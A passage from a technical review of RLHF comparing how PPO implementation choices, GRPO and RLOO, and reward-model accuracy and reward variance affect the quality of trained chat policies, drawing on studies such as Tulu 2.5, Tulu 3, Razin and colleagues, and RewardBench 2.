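Ahmadian and colleagues also looked for the parts of PPO that caused problems. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly if anything. When they made the advantage rely more on the value model's estimates and less on the rewards that actually followed, the policy's reward fell. This fits the Tulu 2.5 team's experience that training became unstable when the value estimates were out of date.

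### Varying the reward model and the algorithm together

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) came closest to comparing the effects of PPO implementation choices and the reward model in one experiment. They trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model with PPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

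GRPO resembles PPO but has no value model. It samples several answers to a prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. With scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the best answer gets an advantage of about 1.34. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this advantage.

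Hou and colleagues normalised the scores this way for PPO as well, which put the two reward models' scores on a common scale. The Tulu 2.5 comparison had no common scale.

The table gives the average over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The SFT model's average was 50.7.

| Reward model | PPO, 4 answers per prompt | GRPO, 4 answers | PPO, 16 answers | GRPO, 16 answers |
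|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model raised the average in all four comparisons, by about one point overall. Changing the algorithm never moved the average by more than 0.3 points, and the direction varied. Sampling 16 answers instead of 4 added 0.9 points with the smaller reward model but only 0.2 with the larger one, so extra sampling made up for some of the smaller model's weakness.

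These benchmarks have definite right answers, and the larger reward model's advantage on them didn't carry over to general chat, which is what open chat models were built for. Hou and colleagues tested general chat with AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, leaving out its reasoning questions, and the policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data. The Tulu 2.5 researchers suspected the same of their larger reward model trained on mixed data.

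GRPO, which has no value model, was less stable in training until Hou and colleagues shrank the negative rewards. Their table shows a small difference between PPO and GRPO when both worked, so we can't infer much from it about how badly a faulty algorithm would have done.

Even the working PPO implementations made only partial use of the reward models. On reasoning tasks, PPO produced much smaller gains than best-of-N sampling with the same reward models. When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising but most benchmark scores soon levelled off. They name inaccurate reward models and the optimisation method as possible causes, but their experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

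Two other experiments show that the effects of training choices and the reward model interact. Ivison and colleagues found that the best β differed between reward models. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores and compared RLOO with RAFT, a method that samples several answers and fine-tunes the policy only on the one with the highest score. Heavy noise lowered the reward much more under RAFT than under RLOO. Noise can easily give the wrong answer the highest score, and RAFT discards the rest, while RLOO learns from all of them. How much a reward model's errors hurt training thus depends partly on the algorithm, at least when the errors are random.

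None of these studies tested reward models of different measured accuracy with both good and bad versions of PPO. The effect sizes also come from different base models and measures. A point on a benchmark average, a hundredth on a reward score and ten points of win rate have no common scale, so ranking the effects across papers would be guesswork.

### Does implementation only decide whether training works?

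The results can be reconciled if implementation determines whether PPO works at all, and the data and reward model determine how good the policy then gets. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Basic PPO badly degraded the code models until Xu and colleagues refined it, and Hou and colleagues got nearly equal results from two working algorithms.

The claim is impossible to refute because almost any disappointing run can be dismissed as one that "didn't work". It is fairer to count a run as working if the policy beats its SFT model. The chat policy that Xu and colleagues trained with a β of 0.2 meets that standard, scoring 0.629 against the SFT model's 0.532, but it gained only about half as much as the policy trained with a β of 0.1. RLOO with four answers also beat REINFORCE by six to nine points under the same reward models, a difference that doesn't depend on the weak PPO baseline.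 Implementation and settings can clearly affect quality too.

The reward model can determine whether training works. In the TL;DR reproduction, the same code failed twice with 1B models but trained good policies at the larger sizes. The SafeRLHF policy often refused to answer, though the version of PPO that trained it had worked well on other pairs.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, once a group had a stable version of PPO and a sensible KL penalty, further refinements to chat training mattered less than the choice of preference data. The evidence that they also mattered less than the reward model, with the data held fixed, is much weaker. It consists of a difference of about one point in reasoning performance in *Does RLHF Scale?* and differences in Tulu 2.5 that are close to the noise between runs.

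### What later open recipes did

*Tulu 3* (2024), the successor to Tulu 2.5, tested the algorithms again on an early version of its new SFT model, using UltraFeedback preference data. The SFT model averaged 55.7, and PPO reached 55.5 at best. The highest score, 57.3, came from a version of DPO that divides an answer's log probability by its length. With other settings, the same version of DPO scored as low as 46.8 on the same data, so tuning alone changed the result by more than ten points.

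Later in development, the team trained one reward model on the preference data it was using for DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO performed slightly worse than DPO and used 14 times as much machine time, taking about 28 hours on two machines compared with 4 hours on one. The team hadn't tuned the reward model and thought that more work could have improved PPO. But it also found reward models hard to evaluate, since good benchmark scores don't reliably lead to good PPO policies. The team chose DPO for learning from preferences.

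*Tulu 3* kept PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, made up of maths problems and instructions with precise constraints. A correct answer earned 10 and a wrong one 0, minus the KL penalty. For stability, the team adopted several details from the TL;DR reproduction, including training without dropout and penalising unfinished answers.

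Adding a learned reward model's scores to these checks made the results worse. Still, PPO worked best when the value model started from the reward model's weights.

Replacing the reward model with a checker didn't end over-optimization. Policies that moved further from their starting point mostly had lower averages across all the benchmarks. A checker makes few mistakes about whether a sum is right, but it rewards nothing else, so other skills can decline while the reward rises.

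Algorithms without a value model have since become standard alternatives to PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a guide to the mathematics of these methods, presents RLOO as a way to save memory and GRPO as successful on reasoning tasks. It describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true when a program can check the answers. In open-ended chat there is usually no correct answer to check against, so GRPO depends on a learned reward model or another judge, as PPO does.

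## Did more accurate reward models produce better chat models?

Researchers can test whether reward model accuracy limits PPO by training the same SFT model separately with reward models of different accuracy and comparing the resulting policies. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, four such runs ended within 1.2 points of one another. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison a few months later but concluded that more accurate reward models lead to better policies.

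Liu and colleagues first relabelled HH-RLHF, because they didn't trust its labels for measuring accuracy. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair four times, and they kept the pair with GPT-4's label only if at least three of the choices agreed. They also removed pairs with empty or identical answers and pairs whose chosen answer was toxic. They named the cleaned set CHH-RLHF.

In the mixed test set, GPT-4 reversed 1,376 (28%) of the 4,851 labels that remained after cleaning. It reversed 45% in the subset with answers from Anthropic's later chat models. The four choices weren't independent, because the same model was given the same text each time. The prompt also always put the originally chosen answer first, so a bias toward either position would have affected all four.

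Several widely used reward models did badly on CHH-RLHF. One based on GPT-J, an older open language model, ranked 45.3% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Beaver-7B, from the *Safe RLHF* project, ranked 25.4% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. Its errors were systematic, since reversing all its rankings would give about 75% accuracy. Beaver-7B also scored 87.4% on RewardBench's chat section, so its CHH-RLHF inputs may have been in the wrong format, or its scores may reflect a different standard of helpfulness from GPT-4's.

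### Four reward models in the same PPO run

Liu and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, using PPO with four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for each. Starling-34B, the most accurate reward model on CHH-RLHF, scored the final policies. Higher (less negative) scores are better. Human judges also compared the policies' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset.

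| Reward model | Accuracy: harmless, helpful, mixed | Policy score: harmless, helpful, mixed | Human judges: won, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8%, 25.4%, 46.3% | −8.9, −8.6, −8.5 | 51%, 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5%, 70.0%, 70.2% | −8.3, −8.2, −8.2 | 58%, 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6%, 71.4%, 72.0% | −7.9, −7.2, −7.7 | 80%, 8% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8%, 79.5%, 78.2% | −7.1, −7.5, −7.5 | 80%, 2% |

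On the harmlessness and mixed pairs, the policies with more accurate reward models scored higher. If accuracy made no difference, four policies would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The pattern did not hold for helpfulness, where Pythia-6.9B was eight points less accurate than Starling-7B but its policy scored higher.

The size of the improvement doesn't follow accuracy closely either. Going from Ziya-7B to Pythia-6.9B increased accuracy on the mixed pairs by about two points and the share of comparisons won by 22 points. Going from Pythia-6.9B to Starling-7B increased accuracy by another six points but didn't increase the share won, although losses fell from 8% to 2%.

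The scoring is partly circular. Starling-34B is a larger relative of Starling-7B, so a policy trained to score well on the smaller model has an advantage when the larger one scores it. GPT-4 also labelled the pairs used to measure accuracy and ranked the answers in Nectar, the dataset used to train the Starling models. Liu and colleagues chose Starling-34B because its scores for PPO answers agreed reasonably well with human scores, while the GPT-J model's scores didn't.

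The human comparisons, which don't depend on Starling-34B, support the main result. Three postgraduates judged the policies from the two less accurate reward models to be clearly worse, but found little difference between the top two. Starling-34B may therefore have exaggerated Starling-7B's lead on harmlessness.

A bigger problem is that the four reward models differ in more than accuracy. They come from different developers, who used different base models and training data, and their scores may be on different scales. During training, Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward and Starling-7B the lowest, even though Beaver-7B produced the worst policy and Starling-7B the best. The overall level of the scores is arbitrary, so developers can't use reward curves to compare runs with different reward models.

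Cleaner labels also helped DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Training on CHH-RLHF instead of the original data raised the score on the mixed pairs from −10.1 to −9.4 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Starling-34B also did this scoring, so some of the gain may come from teaching the policy GPT-4's preferences.

### The accuracy paradox

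A month later, Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their best T5 policies came from moderately accurate reward models. They trained three sizes of T5 on QA-Feedback, a dataset with 3,853 training examples of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for between a few steps and several thousand.

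| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in PPO | Accuracy of the reward model that judged the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The pattern held on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues think the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones balanced stability with room to explore.

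This is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better than high accuracy. The judges were only about one point more accurate than the best reward models under test, so they could easily miss a real improvement. Picking the best policy from many runs also makes it likely that the winner was trained with a moderately accurate reward model. If accuracy had no effect, the most accurate of ten reward models would produce the best policy only one time in ten.

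The proposed mechanism is also uncertain, because the reward models that produced the best policies behaved differently on each task. On relevance, this reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, and the policy stayed closer to the SFT model. On factuality, the corresponding reward model gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one, and the policy moved further from the SFT model. Longer training also changes the spread of a reward model's scores, so the reward models in this experiment differed in more than accuracy.

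Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of policies and one type of reward model. The largest T5 they used has under a billion parameters, and answering factual questions from supplied passages is a much narrower task than open chat. Their experiment shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, but chat developers can't use it to decide what accuracy to aim for.

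### How a perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

A firmer reason why accuracy alone isn't enough is that training speed depends on reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong, as long as the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others.

A prompt with three possible answers shows how this works. Suppose the SFT model writes a good answer (quality 1) 30% of the time, a middling one (quality 0.5) 69% of the time and gibberish (quality 0) 1% of the time. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

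SFT probability × exp(reward / β)

With β at 0.05, three reward models would have these results:

| Reward model | Scores: good, middling, gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Final probability of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well spread | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 of 3 | 99.99% |
| Bunched | 1, 0.98, 0 | 3 of 3 | 39% |
| One mistake | 1, 0, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | over 99.99% |

The bunched reward model ranks everything correctly, but its gap between the good and middling answers is only 0.02. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the good answer over the middling one by only exp(0.02 / 0.05), or about 1.49. The last reward model scores gibberish above the middling answer, but this does no harm because the good answer scores far above both.

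Training is also slower with the bunched scores. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the first push towards an answer equals its probability times its advantage. The advantage here is the answer's score minus the policy's average score. With the well-spread scores, the average is 0.645, so the push towards the good answer is 0.3 × 0.355, or about 0.107. With the bunched scores, the average is 0.976 and the push is about 0.007, roughly one-fifteenth as large.

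The third reward model's mistake would matter more if gibberish scored highest, but even then it might do little damage at first. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores hardly affect training if they apply only to answers the starting policy almost never writes. The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on, because the highest starting probability it allows for such answers shrinks exponentially with training time.

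### Does rescaling the rewards fix this?

In the three-answer example, multiplying the bunched scores by 25 widens the gap between the good and middling answers from 0.02 to 0.5. The final probability of the good answer rises to 99.99%, and the first push becomes stronger than with the well-spread scores. Dividing β by 25 would have the same effect on the final policy, because the formula depends only on the reward divided by β.

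Real training is harder to fix this way because one β applies to thousands of prompts. If a reward model's scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, multiplying them all by 25 nearly removes the KL penalty where they were far apart. Each update also relies on a small sample of answers, and larger rewards magnify the sampling noise along with the useful signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

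They had also put all their reward models on a common scale, so a difference in units can't explain those results.

GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt. If four sampled answers include one good answer and three middling ones, the good answer gets an advantage of 1.73 with either the bunched or the well-spread scores. But GRPO also magnifies small score differences, even when they are only noise. The effect of bunching therefore depends on the algorithm, and PPO that normalises advantages across a whole batch falls somewhere in between.

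### Accuracy on whose answers?

Razin and colleagues tested their theory with Pythia 2.8B, using RLOO because it needs less compute than PPO. They treated scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of answer pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from other models. They also built an artificial reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

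| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,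 0.94.

The negative correlations with accuracy come partly from including the squeezed reward, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance has its own effect therefore depends on the squeezed reward, which would not arise by accident in training.

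The results clearly show that accuracy on other models' answers can mislead. Of the five reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate on standard UltraFeedback pairs and the least accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score. Razin and colleagues report that such reward models worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause over-optimization. Open groups in 2023 usually measured accuracy on pairs of other models' answers.

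Accuracy also mattered more the longer training went on. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with the true reward and could eventually fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting policy. A wide spread of rewards speeds up early progress, while accuracy affects how far the policy can safely be trained. Chat developers often train for only one or a few passes, so a reward model that improves the policy slowly can be a handicap even if it would eventually produce a better one.

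In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models that scored between 65.4% and 90.9% on RewardBench. The best reward model differed from policy to policy and wasn't always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it raised their reward the most, but their true quality didn't rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate.

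Razin and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with GRPO but did not test PPO. The slow-training result should broadly apply to PPO, since it also follows the gradient of the reward, but PPO's clipping, value model and normalisation could change the size of the effect.

### RewardBench 2 and seventeen PPO runs

*RewardBench 2* reports the largest PPO comparison of reward models discussed here. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data and a β of 0.05. It also tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 sampling from the same SFT model on seven benchmarks.

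Benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The factuality section was the best predictor, perhaps because recognising false statements helps on many kinds of task. PPO results were different. The table groups the 17 reward models by how they were related to the policy. The best-of-16 and PPO averages come from different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a column.

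| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3 8B and trained on Tulu preference data, some with Skywork data added | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu 3 8B, with poor scores | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
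| 2 built on Tulu 3 8B and trained only on Skywork data | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

The SFT model averaged 54.1 before PPO. The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points in average score. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that averaged 60.2, slightly above the 59.8 for the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model.

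Very bad reward models did harm the policy. For comparison, the team deliberately made poor reward models by flipping preference labels. The worst one picked the right answer out of four only 6.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and PPO with it lowered the policy's average score by 16 points. A reward model that scored 42.0 still raised the policy's average by more than two points.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the published benchmark scores and the PPO average is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model. Among the 14 reward models in the other three rows, the correlation is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest benchmark scores were poorly matched to the policy.

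The mismatch in base model had the largest effect. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also performed best in best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same pre-trained Llama model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the gain from PPO.

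Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO lowered scores less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right base model but different prompts, and the policies trained with them scored about two to three points below the matched ones.

It is less clear why the base model matters so much. The team found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, but the Llama-based reward models still picked good answers from the Tulu model in best-of-16. The gaps between their scores might have been poorly suited to the KL penalty, though lowering β to 0.0325 didn't close the performance gap, so a small change in the penalty isn't enough. A mismatched reward model may also be a poor starting point for the value model, if the runs followed the *Tulu 3* practice of initialising the value model from the reward model.

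The team tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint from any point in training, which also makes the matched reward models look more alike. If a less accurate reward model let the policy over-optimize earlier, this procedure would pick a checkpoint from before the decline. A developer who trained to the end with one fixed setting might see a larger difference.

DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, close to the best PPO result of 60.7. PPO with several reward models of very different accuracy therefore led to about the same quality as DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The team advises copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model.

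### Predicting the policy before training

Best-of-N sampling can also fail to predict the result of PPO, even though it tests a reward model on a policy's own answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes PPO runs with Llama 3.2 1B as the policy and UltraRM as the source of true scores. Three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-N, but policies trained with two of them soon got worse through over-optimization, which best-of-N sampling from a fixed model couldn't reveal.

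Reasoning tasks show a similar pattern. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that reward models with higher measured accuracy on individual reasoning steps tend to be better at guiding a policy's answers. The correlation is too weak to predict which of two reward models will do better, and the ranking changes with the policy.

A more promising measurement combines accuracy with spread. If a policy has moved only slightly from the SFT model, its gain in quality is approximately

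covariance of reward and quality / β

where the covariance is taken over the SFT model's answers to a prompt. It is large only if good answers tend to score higher and the differences in score are substantial. In the three-answer example, it is 0.056 for the well-spread reward model, 0.008 for the bunched one and 0.103 for the one with a mistake. A developer who used accuracy would reject the third reward model, although it would improve the policy fastest at first.

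*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a practical check, based on covariances, for developers who want to replace one reward model with another. The developers sample about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and score them with both reward models, on the scales that training will use. For each behaviour they want to check, such as length, they calculate its covariance with the change in score across the answers to each prompt, then average the covariances over the prompts.

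Suppose four answers to a prompt have 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance between length and score change is 12.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths, about 56 tokens, gives 0.22. If the average of this value over all prompts is also positive, training with the new reward model should produce longer answers than training with the old one.

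Developers can also use this calculation to forecast quality if they have a better judge to rate the sampled answers. Without one, they can predict longer answers or more refusals, but not whether the policy will improve. The sign of the result predicts only the direction of a change, and estimating its size requires data from an earlier change of reward model in the same training setup. The forecast also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the recipe includes tracking the KL divergence and repeating the measurement on new answers during training.
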